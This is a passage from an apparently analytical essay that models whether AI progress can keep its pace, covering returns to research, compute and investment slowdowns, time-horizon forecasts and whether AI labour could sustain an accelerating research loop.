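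That description depends on the upward adjustments. With research effort tripling every year, an *r* of 5 would require algorithmic efficiency to rise 243-fold a year, which is more than the most optimistic published estimate. AI research most likely has much better returns than research in the economy as a whole and clearly worse returns than research on chips. Moore's law shows that steady doublings can continue for decades as ideas get harder to find, but AI developers would need to increase research effort much faster than chipmakers did to keep up their current pace for that long.

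### Signs in published papers

Besides growth rates, team sizes and reference lists may also indicate whether ideas are getting harder to find. As a field builds up knowledge, newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute, and they may respond by specialising and working in larger teams. Economists call this the burden of knowledge. Harrison (2024), in *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, looked for signs of it in 5,186 papers from 12 long-running journals and conferences, published between 1983 and 2023, and in 1,422 widely cited preprints. Teams and reference lists grew over time, and they grew faster in the preprints.

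A reader objected in the comments that other explanations are just as likely. The reader said that graduate students now have to publish more papers, and that joining one another's projects is an easy way to do it. Citation habits may also have changed. The reader suspected, but gave no figures to show, that the number of papers was growing faster than the number of researchers, which would make ideas look easier to find.

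Harrison conceded that the original wording was too strong and that the results only slightly strengthened a view held on other grounds. One was that teams of inventors on patents have also grown, which academic habits can't explain. The concession seems right, because a paper is not a fixed amount of progress. Even if each paper now takes more people, that doesn't show that each improvement in AI takes more people. The reader's comparison of papers with researchers has the same weakness.

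In a much larger study, *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined whether researchers are concentrating on too few ideas. They took the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract of 7.2 million computer science papers published between 1990 and 2025. They then measured how unevenly attention was spread among keywords using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all keywords are equally common and approaches 1 when a few dominate. The coefficient was flat for decades, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 starting in 2017, the year the Transformer was introduced. More than half of all moves researchers made between the main branches of computer science were into AI.

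Lu and colleagues also tracked how ideas appear and disappear, treating each noun in the abstracts as an idea. A noun had to appear in at least ten papers in two consecutive years to count, and the researchers considered it dead after three years below that level. New ideas surged after AlexNet in 2012 and again after the Transformer, and each surge faded. Each time, the number of ideas in use rose towards a ceiling and then fell. The drop was slight after AlexNet and sharp after the Transformer. The researchers see signs of a similar decline after large language models, but say the period since 2022 is too short for a firm conclusion.

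In the usual growth models, ideas get harder to find because researchers have already taken the easy ones. Lu and colleagues argue that researchers can also make the next breakthrough less likely by crowding onto the current one, since new approaches often combine ideas that most of the field has neglected. In the research equation, crowding would probably show up first as a lower λ, because more people would be duplicating one another's work. Hiring more researchers would then help less than spreading the existing ones over more topics.

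Word counts are a loose measure of ideas. A technique can disappear from abstracts because it has become too common to mention or has a new name. A field may also sensibly concentrate on a method because it works, as the researchers acknowledge. Throughout these cycles, AI produced more new ideas and lost fewer old ones than other branches of computer science, and algorithmic efficiency kept rising while the field focused on fewer ideas. The study is therefore better evidence about where a successor to current methods might come from than about how much research effort the next doubling will require.

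The timing is also uncertain. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compares the vocabulary of randomly paired papers and also finds that topics in computer science have become more alike, while those in physics and mathematics have hardly changed. But the decline in variety has been nearly linear since well before large language models, and it seems to have slowed slightly since 2021. On this measure, computer scientists were already gradually converging on deep learning, and the pressure on new ideas has not obviously worsened in recent years.

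## What happens if compute and staff grow more slowly?

If *r* is about 1, AI developers have kept algorithmic efficiency rising by expanding their research at about the same rate. Expanding it more slowly would then slow algorithmic progress, and probably also the growth of training compute, which needs the same chips and money. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker use this reasoning to forecast when AI will reach given time horizons.

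### From compute to time horizon

The forecast starts from two trends. Between 2019 and 2025, time horizon doubled about every seven months, and the computing power that OpenAI used for training and experiments also grew exponentially. The researchers estimated OpenAI's spending from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, then converted dollars into operations, partly by guessing which chips the company used. On a logarithmic plot, the lines for compute and time horizon have nearly the same slope.

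The model assumes that time horizon depends only on effective compute, *A* × *T*. The growth rate of time horizon is then

$$g_H = \gamma\,(g_T + g_A)$$

where γ (gamma) is the percentage by which time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. For algorithmic progress, the researchers use the growth equation with experimental compute as its only input, so in balanced growth $g_A = r\,g_E$. They also assume that training and experiments keep fixed shares of total R&D compute. Both then grow at the same rate as the total, $g_C$, which gives

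$$g_H = \gamma\,(1 + r)\,g_C$$

Time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates, so if *r* was constant, γ must have been too. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute eventually halves the growth rate of time horizon.

Two quantities can rise together without one causing the other, so the researchers looked for separate evidence about γ. They used two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each with several sizes of model trained by much the same methods. Time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, over a roughly ten-thousandfold range. After the researchers corrected for models trained on an inefficient mix of size and data, a single slope explained 95% of the variation within each family and benchmark. They estimated γ at about 0.45, so ten times the compute multiplies time horizon by about 2.8.

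This supports the model but doesn't prove it. The researchers inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and the lines flatten slightly for the largest models. Other theories could also produce a constant γ.

### If compute growth halves

Rounding γ to 0.5 and *r* to 1 makes the effect easy to follow. In terms of doubling times, the first equation becomes

$$\frac{1}{d_H} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{d_T} + \frac{1}{d_A}\right)$$

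Suppose R&D compute doubles every 7 months. Algorithmic efficiency then doubles every 7 months as well, and so does time horizon. Now let the growth rate of compute halve, so that compute doubles every 14 months. Training runs slow down at once, but algorithms keep improving at their old rate for the moment:

$$\frac{1}{d_H} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{14} + \frac{1}{7}\right) = \frac{3}{28}, \qquad d_H \approx 9.3 \text{ months}$$

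The doubling time of time horizon then lengthens further as algorithmic progress slows, and ends at 14 months. The table shows the adjustment for two values of λ.

| Years after compute growth halves | Doubling time of time horizon, λ = 1 | Doubling time of time horizon, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| before | 7 months | 7 months |
| 0 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| 1 | 11.8 | 10.3 |
| 2 | 12.8 | 11.0 |
| 3 | 13.4 | 11.6 |
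| 5 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| long run | 14 | 14 |

The published forecast leaves out this adjustment and uses the last row from the start.

The first jump in doubling time is smaller if *r* is high, because more of the growth in time horizon then comes from algorithms. The doubling time would first rise from 7 months to 8.4 with an *r* of 2, and to 10.5 with an *r* of 0.5. Scale-dependent improvements would make the jump bigger, because they would slow immediately too.

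Companies could postpone the jump by giving training a larger share of their compute. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* suggests that this could keep training runs growing fivefold a year for another year or two after growth in a company's total compute slows. Raising the share of compute used for final training runs from about 10%, OpenAI's level in 2024, to 40% would quadruple training compute and cut compute for experiments by only a third, but a company can't do this many times.

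### The forecast

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker projected future compute from OpenAI's forecasts of its spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that computation per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate, and that after 2030 compute would keep growing at its 2029–2030 pace. On these assumptions, compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

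In the resulting forecast, AI systems reach a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. The one-week horizon is delayed by about two years, and the one-month horizon at 80% reliability by seven years.

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the doublings needed to reach them fall in the slow period. The working-month milestone is about two doublings beyond the working-week milestone, and it is delayed by about two more years. Each doubling in the slow period therefore takes roughly a year longer than it would have on the old trend.

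The delays also depend heavily on the assumption that γ stays constant. When the researchers let γ decline with scale, as the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data suggests it might, the one-week horizon was delayed by seven years instead of two. This version fitted the data slightly better, but a small bend in data from two model families is weak evidence for five extra years of delay. If γ rises with scale, the main forecast overstates the delays.

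The choice of starting trend matters at least as much. METR later estimated that time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with the seven months used in the forecast. At that pace, time horizon would grow from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 to a working month in the second half of 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. The slowdown would then delay this milestone very little and mainly affect later ones.

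The faster trend is also a problem for the model. If time horizon grows in proportion to compute, its faster growth should have required compute to grow faster too. But OpenAI's R&D compute probably grew about 2.5-fold in 2025, more slowly than its long-run trend of roughly 3.3-fold a year. Reasoning models, better data or help from AI systems may have raised time horizon in ways the model leaves out. The proportional rule therefore gives a reasonable estimate of how much a compute slowdown would reduce growth in time horizon, but it is a poor guide to the date of any milestone.

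### Adding researchers to the model

The least plausible assumption is that research labour makes no difference. A laboratory with plenty of chips and no researchers would not discover much. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker chose the assumption partly for simplicity and partly because computing power may be the main bottleneck. In an appendix to *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* they add staff, growing at the rate $g_L$ and with weight *w* in research effort:

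$$g_H = \gamma\,\Big[\big(1 + r(1 - w)\big)\,g_C + r\,w\,g_L\Big]$$

They use an earlier estimate for OpenAI in which *w* is 0.67 and *r* is 0.95, and they assume that staff grows 1.6-fold a year. With compute growing 3.3-fold a year, the two terms in the square brackets are

$$1.31 \times 1.19 \approx 1.56 \ \text{(compute)} \qquad\qquad 0.64 \times 0.47 \approx 0.30 \ \text{(staff)}$$

Halving the growth of compute removes 0.78 from a total of 1.86, so time horizon grows 42% more slowly rather than 50% more slowly. The researchers put the slowdown at about 45%. Human staff has little effect on the forecast, even with two thirds of the weight in research, because it has grown much more slowly than compute and because training compute raises time horizon directly.

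For the same reason, a shortage of skilled researchers would matter less than a shortage of chips. If OpenAI stopped hiring, the formula implies that time horizon would eventually grow only about 16% more slowly. Top researchers are certainly scarce. In 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered some of them enormous pay, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Hiring from another company doesn't add researchers to the field, so staff growth at a successful company overstates how fast the whole field can expand.

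AI labour could change the forecast much more. To keep the doubling time of time horizon unchanged after compute growth halves, total research labour would have to grow about 5.5-fold a year instead of 1.6-fold. No company could hire people that fast for long, but AI systems doing research might supply the difference. But the formula assumes that extra labour can always make up for missing compute. If researchers, human or AI, mostly wait for experiments to finish, extra labour will help less and the original forecast will be more accurate.

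### Is compute growth slowing?

The world's supply of compute is growing more slowly than it did in 2023, but this has barely affected the leading companies so far. All the estimates in the table come from Epoch AI.

| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2023 | about 6-fold | 5 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
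| World stock of AI computing power | 2025 | about 3-fold | 8 months |
| OpenAI's computing power | 2024 and 2025 | about 4-fold | 6 months |
| Training compute of the largest language models | since 2020 | about 5-fold | 5 months |

Nvidia's H100 chip drove the surge in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI finds some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. They may also reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips. Epoch AI had earlier estimated growth since 2022 at 3.3-fold a year, but it fitted a single line through the surge and the slower period after it, which hid the slowdown.

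OpenAI's R&D compute and time horizon have doubled at about the same rate. If that relationship held and a leading company's compute grew only as fast as chip sales, its time horizon would double about every nine months.

The leading companies' compute has grown faster than chip sales because they have taken a larger share of the world's computing power, which can't continue indefinitely. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of it at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, a 20% share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five. Epoch AI concludes that their compute growth will have to slow towards the world's rate within a few years, unless chip production speeds up. The estimates of each company's compute are rough, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact share.

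Epoch AI estimates that capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power rose 2.6-fold. Running an agent depends heavily on memory and on how fast chips exchange data, and newer chips have improved both. The extra capacity helps a company that wants to use AI systems as researchers, but it does less for ordinary pretraining, so 2.6-fold is the better figure for the slowdown model.

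### Factories, memory and power

Larger expansions take longer to build. Companies can rent a few hundred chips almost at once, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. A large data centre takes one to two years, a very large one with its own power plant two to three, and a new chip factory four to five. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between planning the investment and using the compute. Since investors want to see returns before they pay for the next expansion, longer waits slow growth. On this reasoning, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of computing hardware around 2035 instead of 2030.

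That forecast may be too pessimistic. It started from OpenAI's compute growing 2.2-fold a year, and the company's compute spending has since grown about threefold a year. Construction can also go much faster than usual, as when xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

Memory is currently a tighter limit. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which moves data to the processor quickly. Only three companies make it in quantity. Its share of the cost of an AI chip's components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63%, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, describes memory as becoming a binding constraint as models grow. Epoch AI reports that supplies of advanced processor wafers and of the packaging that joins processors to memory have also been tight since 2023. Renting an AI chip cost about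 30% more in the spring of 2026 than at the start of the year, although chips normally get cheaper for the same performance.

Power limits have not yet stopped the largest AI data centres from growing. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that, since mid-2024, the record power capacity of a single site has doubled every ten months and the record computing capacity every seven. Computing capacity has grown faster because chips now do more computation per watt.

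Even an optimistic view of these limits implies that growth in training compute will slow somewhat. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* found that training runs of $2 \times 10^{29}$ operations would probably be feasible by 2030, given hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. That is 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model and the largest training run in Epoch AI's published summary. Reaching that scale by the end of 2030 would require training compute to grow about threefold a year, well below the fivefold annual growth since 2020.

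### Can investment keep growing?

Five companies (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) build much of the world's AI infrastructure. Their capital spending has grown about 70% a year since 2023, while the cash from their operations has grown 23% a year. Epoch AI calculated that if these trends continued, the spending would exceed the cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026. The companies remain profitable because accountants spread the cost of equipment over several years, but further growth in spending increasingly depends on savings, loans or new shares.

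Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI compute. Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for this programme and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Most of the loans rely on promises from Broadcom and Google, which both profit from the chips, to cover part of the losses if payments stop. For the chip financing, lenders charged 5.75% interest on most of the debt that Broadcom backed and 8.5% on a riskier portion that it did not back. This arrangement can support a much larger expansion as long as revenue keeps growing, but it would make a fall in revenue more damaging.

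Analysts expect hyperscalers' capital spending to level off. The average forecast in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* rises from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stays between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. If a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year, the total computing power these companies have bought would roughly double in 2027 but grow only about 1.5-fold in 2029 and again in 2030. At that 1.5-fold rate, the time horizon would double about every 20 months under the proportional rule. But analysts have been too cautious before. Their forecast for 2026 rose from roughly $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026).

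If spending levelled off, that alone would not show that AI research was no longer worth the money. Soto and colleagues note that investment could slow because expected returns had fallen, but also because companies had built enough capacity or borrowing had become harder.

In the longer term, the size of the economy limits how fast spending on compute can grow. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI estimates that once the leading companies can no longer take a larger share of existing compute, sustaining fourfold growth would require total spending to more than double every year. If spending only doubled each year and the world economy grew 3% a year, AI investment would pass 10% of world output in about three and a half years and equal all of it in seven. If spending instead grew at its recent rate of 70% a year, it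 would reach those levels in about four and a half years and nine years.

If AI itself made the economy grow much faster, though, the world could afford far more computing. Investment would still eventually have to stop outgrowing the economy, but compute could keep growing quickly for as long as output did.

Without such an acceleration, compute would still grow. Even flat spending adds chips every year, and each year's chips are better. If AI investment settled at a fixed share of an economy growing 3% a year, and computation per dollar kept improving by 30% a year, compute would in the long run grow about 1.3-fold a year. By the proportional rule, time horizon would then double roughly every 28 months, about four times the doubling time in the trend from 2019 to 2025.

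## Can AI systems doing research make up for harder ideas?

The strongest reply to the case for longer doubling times is that AI labour adds to research effort. If AI systems can do researchers' work, a company can expand its research without hiring, and each better model is also a better researcher.

AI systems already do a sizeable share of the work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes the method. Anthropic staff sorted the company's model R&D into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and used Anthropic's own models to rate how far AI had automated it. The company published only the totals, so outsiders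 can't check the ratings.

If Claude instantly did the 26% of the work it leads and people did the rest as before, the same staff would finish in 74% of the time, making research 35% faster. The real effect could be smaller, because supervising Claude takes time, or larger, because Claude also helps with the work that people lead. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, shows that AI's effect on research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the remaining bottlenecks are.

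Other company figures are just as hard to convert into research effort. OpenAI's research organisation runs 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday, but this measures running time, not discoveries (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*). Anthropic also tested research judgement by comparing Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude's success rate rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

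### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues ask under what conditions AI progress would keep speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as people and chips. They describe a feedback loop in which better algorithms produce more capable models, and those models add to the research effort that produces better algorithms.

Let *v* be the percentage by which capability rises when algorithmic efficiency (*A*) rises by 1%, and let *u* be the percentage by which research effort rises when capability rises by 1%. In the research equation, $dA/dt = \delta R^{\lambda}A^{\phi}$, a 1% rise in *A* then affects the flow of improvements in two ways. It changes the flow by φ% directly, through the effect of past discoveries, and by λ*uv*% through the loop. The growth rate is the flow divided by *A*, so it rises only if the flow rises by more than 1%:

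$$\phi + \lambda u v > 1$$

Subtracting φ from both sides and dividing by β, which is 1 − φ, gives

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} \times u \times v = r \times u \times v > 1$$

The product *ruv* is the strength of the loop. If this product is below 1 and outside inputs stay fixed, progress would slow even if AI systems did all the research.

For the return to research (*r*), Cunningham and colleagues use their estimate of 1. They estimate *v* at 6.5 from the relationship between training compute and the ECI, after converting the index to an exponential scale. In plainer terms, doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 ECI points. They had almost no direct evidence for *u*, so they calculated the value it would need:

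$$1 \times 0.15 \times 6.5 \approx 1$$

Each additional ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive.

### How strong is the loop now?

To compare this threshold with experience, Cunningham and colleagues looked at the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive, and one influential study found that it made them less so. In a later survey, Anthropic's technical staff reported a fourfold gain. Spread evenly over 16 points, this comes to

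$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$$

or 9% per point. The strength of the loop is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56 (0.087 is the continuous rate equivalent to 9%). To reach 1, research effort would have had to rise about twelvefold over those 16 points.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In METR's survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold. Benzinga (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Cotra's estimate for Anthropic's researchers was perhaps tenfold. The table applies each figure to the same 16 points, with an *r* of 1.

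| Rise in research effort over 16 ECI points | Rise per point | Strength of the loop | How much stronger the loop would need to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold (METR's survey, low end) | 2% | 0.14 | 7.3 times |
| 2-fold (METR's survey, high end) | 4% | 0.28 | 3.6 times |
| 4-fold (Anthropic's staff survey) | 9% | 0.56 | 1.8 times |
| 10-fold (Cotra) | 15% | 0.94 | 1.1 times |

Most of these figures describe how much people get done, but human work is only part of research effort. If human work has a weight of one third, making people four times as productive raises total effort by a factor of only 1.6, which gives a strength of about 0.19.

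The result is just as sensitive to the return to research. With an *r* of 2, which is still plausible, the fourfold gain would put the loop at 1.13, strong enough to sustain itself. With an *r* of 0.5, it would be at 0.28. The value of *v* may also be too high for a world without new chips. Cunningham and colleagues took it from the effect of training compute, assuming that better algorithms and more compute are interchangeable. If many algorithmic gains depend on ever larger training runs, better algorithms would add less capability once those runs stopped growing.

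The average over 16 points can also be lower than the gain from the most recent points. Cunningham and colleagues expect each ECI point to add more to research than the last, because moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Suppose the first ten points raised research effort only 1.5-fold and the last six supplied the rest of the fourfold gain. Each of the last six would then have added about 18%, which is above the 15% threshold. This invented example shows why Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, even though their average is well below the threshold.

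### Steady doublings and shorter ones

AI labour doesn't have to meet this condition to keep doubling times from lengthening. Write *F* for the strength of the loop, *ruv*, and suppose that outside inputs grow at a rate $g_X$. Leaving aside the capability gained from larger training runs, research effort grows at $g_X + uv\,g_A$. In balanced growth, algorithmic efficiency grows *r* times as fast as that, so

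$$g_A = r\,(g_X + uv\,g_A), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad g_A = \frac{r\,g_X}{1 - F}$$

A loop with a strength of 0.5 therefore doubles the growth that outside inputs would produce alone. If those inputs stop growing, each doubling takes $2^{\beta(1-F)}$ times as long as the last. The table uses *r* = 1 and β = 1.

| Strength of the loop (F) | Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency, with fixed outside inputs | Long-run doubling time, with outside inputs growing 1.5-fold a year |
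|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times as long as the last | 20.5 months |
| 0.2 | 1.7 times | 16.4 months |
| 0.56 | 1.4 times | 9.0 months |
| 0.63 | 1.3 times | 7.6 months |
| 1 | the same | keeps getting shorter |
| 1.2 | 0.9 times | keeps getting shorter |

A new loop with a strength of 0.63 would fully offset a fall in input growth from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, keeping the long-run doubling time at 7.6 months instead of 20.5. With a somewhat stronger loop, the doubling time would settle below 7.6 months. For doubling times to keep shrinking, the loop's strength would have to be at least 1 if outside inputs kept growing, and above 1 if they stopped growing.

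If the fourfold gain is right, AI labour could make up for most of a large slowdown in hiring and chip supply without coming close to an explosion. At a strength of 0.2, it would make up for only about a seventh of the lost growth.

Outside inputs may also depend partly on AI progress. More capable models earn more money, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues leave this economic loop out of their calibration, partly because it works more slowly.

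The equations also treat the loop as instantaneous, but a company has to train a new model before using it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time, and that doubling times can't shrink towards zero unless the time each loop takes does too.

### Naam's weaker loop

Naam argues that the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, while Cunningham and colleagues calculate that it would need to be less than twice as strong. His chart uses their model, so they disagree mainly about the inputs. If *r* is 1, his range implies that research effort rose only 1.3- to 1.6-fold over the 16 ECI points, not fourfold.

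Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to estimate *u*, based on spending instead of surveys:

$$u = q \times S_K$$

Here $S_K$ is AI labour's share of research spending, and *q* measures how much extra AI labour one ECI point is worth. They put *q* at 0.15 to 0.3, meaning that a model one point better is worth roughly 15% to 30% more copies of the old one. If AI labour makes up 10% of spending, the strength of the loop is between

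$$0.10 \times 0.15 \times 6.5 \approx 0.10 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.10 \times 0.30 \times 6.5 \approx 0.20$$

The loop would then have to be five or ten times stronger, which is exactly Naam's range. That range may well come from a similar calculation, since Naam also uses OpenAI's data to argue that the loop is weak.

Estimates based on spending are probably too low, because spending shares are a good guide only when a company already divides its budget well. The rapid growth in OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents suggests that the company is far from doing so, and that extra AI labour is still worth much more than it costs. The fourfold survey figure is probably too high, so the strength of the loop most likely lies between 0.1 and 0.56.

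Under the spending formula, the answer could change quickly if AI labour's share of the budget grew. A rise from 10% to 50% would increase the strength of the loop to between 0.49 and 0.98. At the low value of *q*, it would stay just below 1 even if AI labour took the whole budget. But the estimates of *q* date back to 2023 and combine two studies of different tasks and models, so this apparent ceiling is not very reliable.

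Naam (2026) has a broader reason for scepticism. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that AI systems do much worse at real research than benchmarks suggest. It compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with internal data from two companies, including OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those at Google.

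A constant gap would not weaken the loop, because the loop's strength depends on how much each improvement adds. But Naam also reports that the horizon on OpenAI's real work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, gains in the ECI will add less to research than one would expect from the benchmarks. A few months at one company is limited evidence, and Naam calls for better data. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, likewise accepts that AI is improving itself but doubts that this will lead to a sudden takeoff.

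### When AI can do most research tasks

Tadepalli asks how strong the loop could become once AI systems can do nearly all research tasks. To answer this, Tadepalli divides research into tasks, some of which only people can do. The usual research equation instead adds all research effort into a single number, which implies, implausibly in Tadepalli's view, that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

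In this model, AI progress has to both extend the range of tasks AI can perform (capability) and get more AI labour out of each chip on tasks it can already perform (efficiency). If only efficiency improves, AI systems finish their tasks ever faster, but progress is held up by the tasks people still have to do. If only capability improves, a fixed supply of chips is spread over more and more tasks. Acceleration can sustain itself only if the returns to both capability and efficiency exceed 1.

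For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates that the compute needed to run AI at a fixed level of performance falls about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff grows about 2.4-fold. In continuous rates, the return is

$$\frac{0.92}{0.86} \approx 1.07$$

Tadepalli estimated a return of 3.45 for capability, using the lengths of METR's tasks to calculate that each doubling of time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. Tadepalli attributed 46% of the growth in time horizon to better software and excluded the rest, which came from more compute.

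Both returns are very uncertain. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from the plausible ranges, and both conditions held in 49% of them. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an acceleration. The rate of efficiency progress matters most. Both conditions held in 85% of the combinations with the fastest fifth of rates and in none of those with the slowest fifth.

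These results look far more favourable to acceleration than those of Cunningham and colleagues, but the two calculations are compatible. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much research gains from better models now, while people still do much of the work. Tadepalli's returns describe the loop after AI has taken over most tasks. A loop with a strength of 0.2 or 0.5 today could therefore rise above 1 later, even if ideas keep getting harder to find at the same rate. It could also level off just below 1, since a return of 1.07 is so close to 1 that a small error in the estimate could put the true value below it.

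Tadepalli also assumes that a task's length determines whether AI can do it. Some short tasks may need judgement that AI lacks, in which case the share left to people would shrink more slowly than the model predicts. And the calculation leaves out a possible shortage of compute for experiments.

### Does research have to wait for experiments?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and experimental compute, which measures how well one can replace the other. If it is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for missing compute. If it is below 1, a fixed supply of compute caps research effort, however many AI researchers a company runs.

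Suppose labour and compute start out equally important, and AI then multiplies labour tenfold while compute stays fixed. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 2.58, research effort rises 4.6-fold. If it is 0.5, effort rises 1.8-fold, and no amount of extra labour could more than double it. If it is zero, effort does not rise.

Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. They compared this change in relative price with the change in compute per employee and estimated an elasticity of 2.58. In this version of the estimate, compute seems to be a good substitute for labour, because companies bought much more of it per employee as its relative price fell.

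Whitfill and Wu then counted near-frontier experiments, those on models close to the size of the best ones, instead of raw compute. These experiments became more expensive over these years because models grew faster than computing got cheaper. This gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If it is zero, labour and large experiments would have to grow together, and AI labour could sustain an acceleration only if φ were above 1. They consider a φ above 1 fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then have produced an acceleration on their own.

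Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption. It also puts nearly the same quantity on both sides of the equation they fitted, so the second estimate, which is near zero, is weak evidence that large experiments are essential. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold, when they calculated compute prices differently.

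AI researchers could loosen this limit by learning more from small experiments. Being able to predict the result of a full-sized run from one a thousandth of the size helps, but the bottleneck remains unless that ability keeps improving. Continued improvement may be difficult if the best new methods show their advantages only in large runs.

People can also be a bottleneck. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become one at Anthropic. A company could hand more of the reviewing to AI, but that would reduce human oversight of the systems it was building.

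### Gains that soon run out

AI systems may also use up the improvements they are able to find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare research to picking apples from a tree. People can reach every apple, though slowly. AI agents are quick and cheap but can reach only the lower branches. If agents can reach a share *h* of the apples, the share left on the tree is

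$$h\,e^{-mX - nY} + (1 - h)\,e^{-mX}$$

Here *X* and *Y* are the amounts spent on people and on agents, and *m* and *n* are how fast each finds apples per dollar. Spending on agents shrinks only the first term.

Suppose people alone would pick half of the remaining apples every year, and agents can reach 40% of the apples. If the agents pick all of theirs at once, 60% are left, and people continue to halve that number every year. The agents have put research about nine months ahead, but progress afterwards is no faster than before. Running the same agents again would add nothing. Most other models predict a lasting acceleration because they treat AI labour as interchangeable with human labour or as a constant boost to it.

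Each new generation of agents can find harder improvements than the last, which produces another jump. With frequent releases, the jumps would blend into a fairly smooth trend. For agents to keep the process going by themselves, each doubling of their time horizon would have to let them find enough new improvements to more than double the time horizon of the next generation. Whether it does depends on how many undiscovered improvements are just slightly too hard for current agents, which is very hard to know in advance.

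The evidence that easy gains run out comes mostly from optimisation tasks in early 2026. An agent that Karpathy ran for two days tried about 700 changes to the training of a small language model and found about 20 that helped, which together made training about 11% faster. Karpathy called the gains real but not groundbreaking. In METR's tests on the NanoGPT speedrun, agents found improvements cheaply at first, then nearly stopped finding them after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% speedup, but their returns diminished much more slowly.

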